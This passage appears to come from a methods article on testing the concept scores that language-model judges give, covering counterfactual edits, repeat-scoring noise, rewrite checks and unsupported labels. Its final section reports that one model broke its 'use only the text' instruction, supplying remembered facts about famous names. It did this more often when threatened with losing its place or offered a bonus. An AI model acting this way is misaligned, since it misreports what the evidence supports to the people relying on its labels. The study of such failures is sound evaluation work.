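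This makes sense for measuring how much gender affects a hiring model's output, including its indirect effects. It is less suitable for testing concept scores. If the edit also changes the text about education, the education score should change too, so the tester can't count that change as an error. When testing concept scores, it is better to keep everything else fixed as far as logic allows, even if the edited text describes a slightly unusual restaurant or applicant.

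### CEBaB as a model corpus

Abraham and colleagues started from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They had 183 crowd workers rewrite the reviews, each time with a goal such as making the service positive or hiding any opinion of the food. The resulting corpus has 15,089 texts, between six and seven for each original. It covers four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), each of which can be positive, negative or unknown. Five workers labelled every text for the aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. A label was accepted if at least three of the five workers agreed, and by this standard 99% of the aspect edits achieved their goal. That figure covers only the aspect the editor was asked to change, so it doesn't show whether the rewrite also changed another.

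The ratings show how much each kind of edit matters to readers. These are the average changes in stars:

| Edit | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise removed | −1.02 | −0.53 | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| Complaint removed | +1.37 | +0.91 | +0.91 | +0.48 |
| Complaint replaced with praise | +1.84 | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.72 |

For service, deleting a complaint raises the rating almost as much as replacing it with praise. For food, replacing the complaint raises the rating about half a star more than deleting it. Each figure is an average over a different set of reviews, so the effects don't add up. The separate effects of removing a food complaint and adding praise sum to 2.39 stars, but replacing the complaint with praise directly raises the rating by 1.84. Some figures are also based on far fewer pairs of texts than others. The corpus has 1,316 pairs in which one text complains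 about the food and the other doesn't mention it, but only 208 such pairs for noise.

CEBaB's edits are often far from minimal. Abraham and colleagues measured how many characters each edit changed, as a share of the longer text, and the distribution peaks at about 0.28 and again at 0.77. Some large changes are unavoidable, since removing the food from a review that is mostly about food leaves little text. Editors also differ, but in the 176 cases where the corpus has two edits of the same review with the same goal, the resulting star ratings are mostly within one star of each other.

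The corpus has gaps as a test set for concept scores. Its edits remove, add and reverse concepts, but workers were not asked to negate a concept or to make control edits such as swapping clauses, so a tester has to write those. Toker and colleagues also object that the reviews are short and simple, with only four concepts and few relationships between them. Their own texts average more than 300 words and involve at least eight concepts, but a language model wrote all of them.

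Few other datasets have so many human edits. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) tried a cheaper method, which pairs a review with another real review that has the same labels on every aspect except one. This gave them 74,574 pairs from CEBaB's training texts, compared with 19,684 from human edits. Both kinds of pair worked well for training a model to imitate how another model responds when one aspect changes. The matched pairs are weaker for testing a concept score, because the two reviews also differ in ways the labels don't capture, such as the dishes and the writer's temper. Those differences may average out over thousands of pairs, but they make any single pair weak evidence about the score.

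### From causal effects to a table of responses

Abraham and colleagues made their edits to measure how much a concept affects a classifier. Let N(x) be the classifier's output for a review x, for example a predicted star rating. The individual causal concept effect of changing concept C from c to c′ is

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[N(X) | do(C = c′), same dining experience] − N(x)

The first term is the output to expect for a review of the same visit if C alone had been different. The "do" means setting C to the new value, as opposed to looking for reviews that happen to have it. Nobody can observe the review that the same customer would have written about a politer waiter, so the edited review x′ takes its place:

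estimated ICaCE = N(x′) − N(x)

The average over all n pairs in which C changes from c to c′ is the causal concept effect:

estimated CaCE(C, c → c′) = (1/n) × the sum of N(x′) − N(x) over the pairs

To test concept scores, replace the classifier's output with the score for a concept. If s_j(x) is the score for concept j, and x_e is the text after edit e, the response is

Δ(e, j) = s_j(x_e) − s_j(x)

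Calculating this for every edit and concept gives a table with a row for each edit and a column for each concept. In each row, the target response is the entry for the concept that the edit changed. The other entries are off-target responses, except those for concepts that the edited concept entails.

Results are also easier to judge when the output is a concept score rather than a star rating, because the labels determine the right answer. There is no obvious right answer to how many stars a review should lose for a rude waiter, so Abraham and colleagues needed human ratings for comparison.

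### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two scorers, A and B, each grade the lobster review from 0 to 10 for praise of the food, praise of the decor and complaint about the service. Both give it 9, 9 and 8. These invented figures show how the three scores change after each edit:

| Edit | Scorer | Food | Decor | Service complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food removed | A | −9 | 0 | 0 |
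| Food removed | B | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Waiter removed | A | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Waiter removed | B | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Clauses swapped | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clauses swapped | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each removal has one target response, which should be negative, so we compare the sizes of these responses. The mean size is (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5 for A and (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 for B. The two removals also produce four off-target responses for each scorer. A's are all 0, and B's have a mean absolute value of (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.25.

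The two scorers are indistinguishable on the unedited review, and swapping its clauses changes neither one's scores. A tester who made only edits of this kind, however many, would find both perfectly invariant. The removals reveal a difference, since B still gives the food 7 out of 10 when the review no longer mentions any food. Removing the lobster makes the review less favourable, and B lowers its decor score and raises its complaint score. Removing the rude waiter makes the review more favourable, and B raises its food and decor scores. B would behave this way if each score depended partly on its concept and partly on the review's general tone.

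Taking absolute values before averaging is important here. With their signs kept, B's off-target responses average (−2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.25, which looks harmless. Klein found similar cancellation in real data, using scores from probes, which are small linear models that read a concept off a language model's internal activations. Probe scores are only a partial guide to scorers that answer a prompt. With training data in which food and service were uncorrelated, changing the opinion of the food moved the service scores read from one language model by a median of 0.07 of the gap between good and bad service with signs kept, and 0.25 without them. The scores for individual reviews moved a good deal, but in directions that mostly cancelled out. Signed averages are still worth reporting because they show whether the errors lean one way.

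A score that responds strongly to edits of its target concept may also respond to edits of other concepts, so those responses need a separate test. For Klein's most accurate service probes, editing what the text said about service moved the score by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, close to the ideal of 1. Editing only what it said about food moved the same scores by −0.10 to 0.89 of the gap.

### Repeat-scoring noise as the floor

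B's mean off-target response of 1.25 might mean nothing if its scores vary that much when it rescores an unedited text. Most of the evidence about such noise comes from language models that judge the quality of answers or essays. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models graded the same answers 50 times each. Differences between repeats accounted for 44.7% of the variation in their grades, and the paper concludes that if two answers are graded once each and get an 8 and a 9, that is no evidence that they differ in quality. An average can conceal this variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a judge with nothing changed moved its overall result by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of individual prompts.

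Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next word, reduces the noise but doesn't reliably remove it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores to the sampling temperature, depending on the model, and only one of its eleven judges gave fully repeatable scores at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts at temperature zero varied 0.13% of the time for a Claude Haiku model and 5–10% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On close calls, verdicts varied about 40% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable of seven judges, giving a sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. The tasks differed, and a grade has more ways to vary than a verdict. Noise measured on one task is a poor guide to noise on another, so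 testers have to measure it on their own texts with their own scale.

The floor for off-target responses is the mean absolute response to expect from an edit that does nothing. To estimate it, each unedited text is scored several times under the conditions of the real test, and the absolute differences between pairs of repeats are averaged for each concept. The floor is never zero for a noisy scorer, because absolute values can't cancel. If repeated scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected absolute difference between two of them is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. With σ = 1, B's off-target response of 1.25 would be barely above the floor. Scoring every text ten times, before and after the edit, and using the averages would divide the floor by √10, lowering it to 0.36, so 1.25 would be well above it.

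The edited texts also need to be scored more than once, since an edit can turn a clear case into a borderline one, where scores are noisier. It is also best to look at the whole distribution of score differences, not only the median. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 computer-made transcriptions of tables three times each. All three scores were the same in 68.6% of cases, so the median spread was 0, but the largest was 25 points. In a test with only a few edits, one such jump could be mistaken for a response to the edit.

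For yes/no scores, the floor is the share of unedited texts whose answer changes when they are scored again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends comparing every change with such an unchanged repeat. In its results, the share of outcomes that changed was 28.2 percentage points higher when the judge gave only a label than in a plain rerun.

A scorer that always gives the same text the same score can still change its score after any edit, however trivial. To measure this effect, Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These moved the scores by a median of 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the two classes. But as Klein points out, swapping in a synonym changes a review much less than a human rewrite does, so this second noise floor is probably too low for edits like CEBaB's. A fairer placebo would rewrite about as much text as the real edit.

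Chen and colleagues note that several companies may serve a model under the same name but with different numerical precision, and a request can go to any of them. A tester may then attribute a difference in results to an edit when it came from using two different copies of the model. To prevent this, they fixed the provider for each judge and repeated any request that another provider had answered.

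### How the scale can hide movement

Scorer B raised its food and decor scores from 9 to 10 when the edit removed the waiter. If both scores had started at 10, they could not have risen, and the recorded changes would have been 0. B's mean absolute off-target response would then have fallen from 1.25 to 0.75, although the scorer itself would have been no better. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where reversing a neutral remark about the decor can't lower a complaint score that is already 0.

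Enthusiastic reviews are common and many concepts are absent from any given text, so many scores will start at one end of the scale. The tester can choose some originals with middling scores and can run each edit in both directions, adding a complaint as well as removing one. Dividing each target response by the expected change also helps. Removing the food should have lowered B's score by 9 but lowered it by 2, or 22% of the expected change. For the service complaint, the response was 3 out of 8, or 38%.

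Probabilities have a less visible version of this limit. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is the same size as a fall from 0.55 to 0.46, but the first lowers the odds from 99:1 to 9:1, while the second lowers them from about 1.2:1 to 0.85:1. Comparing log odds instead of probabilities makes such changes near 0 and 1 easier to see. With a yes/no cutoff at 0.5, however, only the second fall would count as a change.

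Coarse scales miss small changes, just as yes/no cuts do, and even a scale with many grades may be coarse in practice. Every judge in Chen and colleagues' study gave at least seven different grades, but some grades were so rare that one judge, GLM-4.7 Flash, offered only two usable cuts. It also gave the same grade on a second scoring 98% of the time. A scorer that uses only a few grades will tend to look repeatable, because coarse grading hides small random variations as well as small responses to the edits, so the noise floor and the number of grades in use belong together in any report.

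### Keeping the edits of one review together

A test with 20 reviews and six edits of each has 120 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because all six edits of a review share its length, its vocabulary and any oddity that makes it easy or hard to score. Suppose, as an extreme invented case, that a scorer responds to every edit of half the reviews and to no edit of the other half. Its sensitivity is 0.5. Because the test sampled only 20 reviews, the 95% confidence interval should run from about 0.28 to 0.72. Treating the 120 pairs as independent would give an interval of about 0.41 to 0.59, which is too narrow.

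The six responses for a review are also linked because each subtracts the original's score. If noise makes the original food score one point too high, all six edits will seem to lower the food score by a point, including edits that have nothing to do with food. In the table of responses, this looks just like a consistent off-target effect. This is the best reason to score the originals more times than any other text.

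Chen and colleagues handle the dependence with a bootstrap. They draw source sentences at random with replacement until they have as many as they began with, include all the edits of each one, and recalculate the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which sentences were in the study. Klein resamples CEBaB in the same way, drawing whole families of reviews that share an original. To compare two scorers, the tester should use the same draws for both, so that both are tested on the same hard reviews.

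Anyone who trains a scorer on part of the data also has to keep each family together. Abraham and colleagues put all versions of a review in the same part of CEBaB (training, development or test). They also offer a smaller training set with only one text from each family, 1,755 texts instead of 11,728, because a model that sees a review next to its edited versions could learn the effect of the edits directly. That model might respond perfectly to new edits of the same kind and still not track the concept in ordinary reviews.

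## Checking that an edit changed only the concept

All of these calculations assume that each edit did what the tester intended. Suppose the tester asks a language model to remove the complaint from the lobster review, and it returns "The lobster was superb and the decor was a delight." The complaint is gone, but the text is also longer, warmer and more polished. If the complaint score falls, the scorer may have responded to the removal of the complaint or to the warmer tone. If the model instead returns "Excellent lobster and decor, but the waiter could have been kinder", the complaint is still there, and "yes" is still the right answer.

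Edits that leave the complaint in place lower the sensitivity of even a perfect scorer. If a share f of the supposed target edits did not change the correct answer, then roughly

measured R = (1 − f)R + f(1 − S)

where R and S on the right are the scorer's values on sound edits. With f = 0.2, a perfect scorer measures only 0.8. A useless scorer that changes its answer after any edit still measures 1.

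### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which rate how good a chatbot's answer is. To measure how much a rating depends on an attribute such as positive sentiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite texts to reverse the attribute and "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos anyway, so the difference in rating between an original and its rewrite combines the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling.

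Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time and leave the original out of the comparison. For a review that complains about the service, the steps are:

1. Have the model remove the complaint.
2. Give the model the result and have it write a complaint back in.
3. Score both rewrites.
4. Subtract the score without the complaint from the score with it.

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling. Let s(x) be the score of text x, and let Re(x, 1) and Re(x, 0) be rewrites of x with the concept present and absent. The estimated effect of the concept is

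δ = s(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − s(Re(x, 0)), if x expresses the concept

δ = s(Re(x, 1)) − s(Re(Re(x, 1), 0)), if it does not

The average of δ over all the texts estimates the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for texts with and without the attribute, because adding it can have a different effect from removing it.

Here is an invented case, with a complaint score from 0 to 10 and a reviewer who can't spell:

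| Text | Complaint | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 8 |
| Complaint removed | no | no | 1 |
| Complaint written back | yes | no | 6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 8 − 1 = 7, while comparing the two rewrites gives 6 − 1 = 5. The difference of 2 is the gap between the original and the text rewritten twice, which should get the same score because both complain about the service. The double rewrite is also a useful control edit, because it changes about as much text as a real rewrite. When Reber and colleagues made this comparison on chatbot answers rewritten for sentiment, the ratings did not return to their original values.

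Whether 5 is the right answer depends on how the scorer treats typos. Suppose it starts at 1, adds 5 for a complaint and adds 2 for typos. A perfect edit, which removed the complaint and kept the typos, would score 3. The true effect is then 8 − 3 = 5, and rewriting twice gives the correct answer. But suppose the scorer adds the 2 points for typos only when there is a complaint, perhaps because sloppy spelling makes a complaint seem angrier. The perfect edit would then score 1, so the true effect on this review is 7, and the single rewrite gives the correct answer. The three scores in the table are the same in both cases, so someone has to delete the complaint by hand, keep the typos and score that text to find out which is true.

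The method is sure to work if two conditions hold. One is that the score is a sum, s = a + b, where a depends on the concept and on features that the rewriter never alters, and b depends on the features that it may alter, such as spelling. The difference between the two rewrites is then

δ = [a(present) − a(absent)] + [b(one rewrite) − b(the other)]

The first bracket is the true effect. The other condition is that the rewriter's side effects come from the same distribution whichever way it changes the concept, which makes the second bracket average to zero. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased under these conditions, and stress that the conditions are sufficient and should not be expected to hold automatically.

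For concept scores, the main worry is the condition on side effects. A model that removes a complaint may also make the rest of the review warmer, then make it less warm when it restores the complaint. Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's would leave the whole effect of tone in place, so a scorer that responded only to tone would seem to respond to complaints. Rewriting twice can remove the effect of the rewriter's style habits, but it can't separate two concepts that the rewriter changes together. It also fails if side effects build up, for example if every pass makes the text a little longer.

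"Excellent lobster and decor." doesn't mention that the waiter was rude, so a model given only that text may write back a complaint about slow service. That is acceptable for a test of service complaints in general but not for a test of rudeness. Also, even if the errors cancel on average, a single pair of rewrites may still differ in ways other than the concept. The method is therefore better suited to measuring average responses than to computing R and S, which count changes one pair at a time.

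Reber and colleagues tested the method on a concept that should hardly matter to a reward model, whether a review begins with a vowel. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change whether each review did. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is therefore −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, on whether length affects a sentiment classifier, both estimates were near zero, though the single-rewrite one drifted slightly. The second rewrite seems to matter most when the original texts look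 least like the rewriter's own prose, as many customer reviews do. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Measuring small effects requires especially clean edits. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use rewrites to find which language-model judges respond to things like formatting and length. They prove that the error in their estimate of this pattern is at most 2(ρ + ε)/λ, where ρ is the systematic error, ε is the error from using a limited sample and λ is the size of the largest real response. Using more rewrites reduces ε but not ρ.

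### When the scorer approves its own edits

Another approach is to keep only the rewrites that pass an automatic check. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this to map how a language model gets from a text to a prediction. In one of the paper's tasks, the model reads a patient's description and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. For each concept, such as sensitivity to light, the model also states which of the three diagnoses the text supports, if any.

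Measuring how the concepts depend on one another requires texts with many combinations of them, so the model writes chains of edited texts. In one example, the starting text is "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". The model has to weaken the link between light sensitivity and migraine, and might return "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The same model then scores the new text on every concept. The edit is accepted if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. If it fails, the model is given the condition it broke and the reasoning behind the scores, and tries again, up to five times.

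The check allows up to two other concepts to change because some concepts naturally change together. But each model had only four or five concepts for this task, so this limit allows half or more of the others to change. The check also compares each rewrite with the text just before it, so changes can add up along the chain. It covers only the listed concepts, and time of onset is not one of them, so it misses the rewrite's added detail that the headache began this morning.

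Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have the model check its own edits. This suits their purpose because the map is meant to show how the model interprets the concepts. If the model classifies light sensitivity as absent after an edit, the map should record it as absent, even if a doctor would disagree. They still list self-checking as a limitation, because the model's judgements of its own edits may be wrong and the errors may spread. They suggest outside validation, human audits or agreement between several models.

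The same procedure is circular when used to test a scorer. It accepts an edit only if the score changed, so R is 1 among the accepted edits however poor the scorer is. Suppose a scorer's output changes for only 30% of removed complaints, independently on each attempt. With one attempt and five retries, the chance of getting an accepted edit for a review is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Real retries are not independent, so fewer reviews would probably have an accepted edit, but R would still be 1.

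The limit on other concepts causes a similar problem for off-target responses. If a scorer lowers its food score whenever a service complaint disappears, the check may reject the edits that would reveal this. The check can also accept bad edits. If the scorer relies on tone, a rewrite that keeps the complaint but makes the rest of the review more cheerful will pass, so the retries may select edits that pass because of the scorer's mistakes.

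There is some evidence of this in a related setting. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe iFlip, a system that keeps revising a text until a classifier changes its prediction. The edits worked better on other classifiers if iFlip stopped at its first success. Wang et al. attribute this to overfitting, in which further revision fits the edits to one classifier's peculiarities.

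A milder overlap is common. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated 569 of 570 rewrites as equivalent to their originals, but it was also one of the judges under test, so the check was not independent, as the paper says. People also reviewed 60 of the pairs. If reviewers find no faulty edits in 60 random pairs, the true share of faulty edits could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence.

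### Holding other concepts fixed or letting them change

Before calling any change in the text a mistake, the tester has to decide what a correct edit would look like. In LIBERTy, changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it, and Toker and colleagues state exactly how, with an equation for each dependent concept. One of their datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses. The nurse's department is

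department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and race is a code from 0 to 3. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry.

One of the interviews is with James, an African American man (race code 0) who works in psychiatry. Suppose his noise term was 0.8. The sum is then 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To make the nurse a woman, the procedure keeps the noise at 0.8 and sets gender to 0. The sum is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care. The procedure then updates every other concept that depends on gender, and GPT-4o writes a new interview from the new values. In the published example, gender and department change in this way.

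The argument for this approach is that changing one fact about a person usually changes others. In this invented world, a female James would have worked somewhere else, and the interview would have reflected that. Toker and colleagues argue that a minimal edit imitates what a human editor does rather than what the process behind the text would have produced. They tested several ways of estimating how much a concept affects a model's prediction, and estimates from language-model edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method based on finding similar existing texts. Gat and colleagues had found the opposite on CEBaB, which has human-written edits.

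This result partly follows from how LIBERTy defines a correct edit. The edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro had to match equations that Toker and colleagues had made up and did not show it. A smaller experiment on the job applications also offers little support for letting the rewriter decide what else should change. The average error was 0.54 when the prompt told Gemini to keep every other concept fixed, and 0.57 when the prompt let it change the concepts that depend on the edited one, although the paper's text calls the second prompt the best. The difference is small and comes from only three models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) accepts that an ideal edit would include the knock-on effects, but calls such edits intractable for text and uses minimal ones instead.

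For concept scores, a stronger reason to hold the other concepts fixed is that this can reveal when a scorer guesses one concept from another. Suppose a scorer guesses a nurse's department from the nurse's gender instead of from what the interview says. The guess may well be right if an edit changes both, but it will be wrong if the edit changes only the gender. However, the scorer may make more errors on the resulting unusual texts than in normal use.

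LIBERTy can still help test concept scores, because it records the intended value of every concept in both texts. But the text doesn't always express those values. Human readers found 94.2% of them stated or implied on average, but only 84.7% in the job applications. Where the text gives no evidence of a value, "not stated" is the correct answer, and a tester who relied on the records would mark it wrong.

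### What the usual quality measures miss

Papers on generating counterfactual edits usually report three automatic measures, which iFlip's authors define as follows. The label flip rate is the share of edits after which the classifier's prediction changes. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embedding vectors, e(x) and e(x′):

similarity = e(x) · e(x′) / (|e(x)| |e(x′)|)

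Fluency is measured by perplexity, which is lower when a small language model, GPT-2, finds each of the text's n tokens (words or parts of words) easier to predict from those before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

If the classifier is the scorer under test and every edit is a target edit, the flip rate equals R. A low value could mean bad edits or an insensitive scorer, so the flip rate can't be used to check the edits. Other papers use "flip rate" to mean the share of edits that change the true label. A tester needs to know that share, but measuring it requires someone or something to judge the true label.

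Similarity measures how much the text changed, but not whether the right part did. "The waiter was rude" and "The waiter was not rude" are likely to be very similar, although the edit reverses the answer. A correct edit that has to delete most of a review will have low similarity. Pushing for more label flips also tends to lower similarity. On news articles, asking Llama 3.3 to change the label flipped it 41.6% of the time, with a similarity of 0.707. With all of iFlip's feedback combined, the flip rate rose to 97.5% and the similarity fell to 0.460.

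Off-target changes can even improve perplexity. If a review is badly spelled, a rewrite that corrects the spelling will probably get a better perplexity than one that keeps the errors, even though keeping them is the better edit. Wang and colleagues found that letting iFlip continue after its first success made the texts more fluent but also changed them more.

The choice of model for judging true labels also matters. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five language models write edits for news topics, film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. They compared 15 judging models with 90 human readers. In one set of sentence-pair edits, written by the small model Qwen2.5-7B, people found that all 45 sampled edits had changed the label. Qwen2.5-7B itself classified only 55.8% of the full set as changed. On the film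 reviews, most judging models erred in the other direction and counted more changes than people did.

The study compared types of judge by how often each came closest to the human result and how often it came furthest from it. Models from a different family than the editor, with no training on the dataset, did best. They came closest 2.17 times for every time they came furthest. For models from a different family that had been trained on the dataset, the ratio was only 0.54, although these were generally the most accurate at the ordinary classification task. Even the best judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The human standard was also imperfect, since agreement between readers was moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

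A tester can also ask a model directly whether an edit preserved everything else. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, shows how easily this fails when the edit is large. He took 80 passages and changed the strength of one claim in each, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A model then reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models had to say whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. These are the shares of altered passages that they wrongly approved:

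| Judge | Only the claim changed | Rest reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

In one case, DeepSeek mentioned the change from "often" to "always", called it minor and approved the passage. With the checklist, judges had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, statement of frequency and so on, which prevented most of these errors. Gemma approved the most altered passages in every condition. It had also written the rewrites, but there was no other rewriter to compare, so we can't conclude that this was the reason. The experiment didn't include good rewrites of whole passages, so we also don't know how many of those the checklist would lead judges to reject.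 Good rewrites may be scarce, since a review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of them.

### A checking procedure

These results suggest keeping the jobs of editing, checking and scoring apart, and finishing the checks before the scorer sees any of the edited texts:

1. For each planned edit, write down which concept scores should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. Include any broader concepts that the edited one entails.
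2. Make the smallest edit that will do the job. Deleting or replacing a clause by hand is best where it leaves a natural text. For anything larger, use a model from a different family than the scorer, and tell it to keep the original's spelling, length and tone.
3. Compare the two texts automatically. A program can show which words changed, confirm that the other sentences are identical and flag large differences in length. It can't decide whether a changed word matters.
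4. Have a third model, from another family again and not trained on the dataset, check each pair against a list of all the concepts. It should list every difference before giving a verdict, and it should not know the scorer's answers.
5. Have at least two people label each text separately, without knowing whether it is an original or an edit. This shows whether any evidence for the concept remains. Then have other readers compare the pairs side by side and look for unintended changes. If there are too many edits to read, take a random sample that includes some that the model rejected, to see whether it is discarding good ones.
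6. Settle the final set of edits, then run the scorer. An edit should not be dropped or rewritten because its score was surprising.

Adding more models at the fourth step has limited value because the models can share biases. Shin and Sala prove that, in a simple model of judging, agreement alone can't show whether judges are responding to quality or to a shared bias, even with unlimited data. If three models all overlook that an edit also made the tone warmer, they will all approve it. Human readers can share blind spots too, but they are less likely to have the same ones as the scorer.

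For large rewrites, it also helps to score texts that have been rewritten twice and report how far their scores differ from the originals'. If deleting a complaint by hand lowers the score by 3 points and a model's rewrite lowers it by 6, the rewrite probably changed something besides the complaint.

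## Scores given without evidence in the text

A hallucinated concept is one that the scorer marks as present although nothing in the text states or implies it. For example, the scorer may still answer "yes" to "complains about the service" after every check confirms that an edited review no longer contains such a complaint. Even if the waiter really was rude that evening, the concept is hallucinated because the review contains no sign of it.

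Evidential validity is the property such a score lacks: the text does not support it. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, separate this property from truth with a two-by-two table. Here it is for a question about occupation, with texts about a person named Sheryl Crow, which is also the name of a famous singer:

| | True of the famous person | Not true of the famous person |
|---|---|---|
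| Supported by the text | "Singer", when the text describes her concerts | "Plumber", when the text describes a plumber with that name |
| Not supported by the text | "Singer", when the text mentions only long walks | "Politician", when the text mentions only long walks |

Checking labels against an encyclopedia would approve the left column, including the unsupported "singer", and reject the right one, including the well-supported "plumber". Human labels may not help either, since people who recognise a name can also supply facts missing from the text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which human coders rated political statements more positively if they carried the name of Austria's Greens and more negatively if they carried the name of the far-right FPÖ.

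### Famous names in silent texts

Wang and Song selected 995 people from those with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages in the year to October 2026. They took each person's occupation, age, country of residence and gender from Wikidata, a public database. Then they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. Some texts contradicted the famous person's details directly, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others contradicted them indirectly, by giving a birth year or mentioning leaking pipes. A third group left out all four details and mentioned only something like joining a choir, and a fourth group matched the famous person's details.

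Each text also appeared with up to four control names. One shared the famous person's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by one small edit, and one was an unrelated invented name of the same region and gender. Because the rest of the text was identical, any systematic difference in the labels had to come from the name.

The three models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The prompt told them to use only what the text "states or clearly implies" and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". In a separate test, they recognised between 93% and 99% of the famous names. These are the differences, in percentage points, between how often each model gave the famous person's real attribute for the famous name and for the invented one:

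| Text | Attribute | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the facts | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out the facts | Occupation | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Leaves out the facts | Age | 0 | 0 | 14.9 |
| Leaves out the facts | Country | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |

No model ever chose the remembered label when the text contradicted it. When the text gave no evidence for any label, only GPT-5.6 Luna used the remembered one. For example, one text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. Luna gave her occupation as entertainment and explained that she "is identified as an entertainer", although the text does not identify her as one.

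The effect depended on recognising a particular person. Names that shared only a first name or a surname with someone famous never produced a remembered label, and the near-identical names did so about 1% of the time. For occupation, the effect was 30.7 points for people who drew steady attention all year, but 7.3 points for those whose page views came in a single month's spike.

In the silent texts about famous names, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 specific labels for occupation, age and country. Of these, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person, including 163 of 167 occupations and all 67 countries. A fact check would count those 354 as correct, but all 359 were wrong under the instructions.

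A codebook (the written rules for labelling) could reasonably allow a model to infer singing from the name Sheryl Crow, since the models also need outside knowledge to get from Winnipeg to Canada. People share names, so the name alone doesn't settle who the text is about, but a text about Sheryl Crow with no other details could well be about the singer. GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour would be wrong whether or not the codebook allowed this inference, because it made the inference inconsistently, giving the remembered occupation only about one time in six.

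All three models often inferred gender from a person's first name when the text did not otherwise indicate it, although Wang and Song counted only "cannot determine" as correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 abstained for 78.1% of the famous names and 83.1% of the invented ones, so it did sometimes give unsupported labels. Wang and Song left gender out of their main measure because an ordinary first name suggests gender just as a famous one does.

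### Incentives, ratings and safeguards

Adding a sentence or two to the instructions made GPT-5.6 Luna fill more gaps. The table gives the same differences between famous and invented names, again for silent texts:

| Added instruction | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Annotators with low accuracy will lose their place | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
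| Specific answers earn a bonus | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

Unsurprisingly, a bonus for specific answers produced more of them. The threat about accuracy matters more in practice, because a researcher might write something similar in good faith. It warned that the labels would be compared with experts' labels, but did not define an accurate label as one that the text supports. If accuracy means being right about the person, a guess that is right 98% of the time looks better than "cannot determine". These instructions barely changed the other two models' answers.

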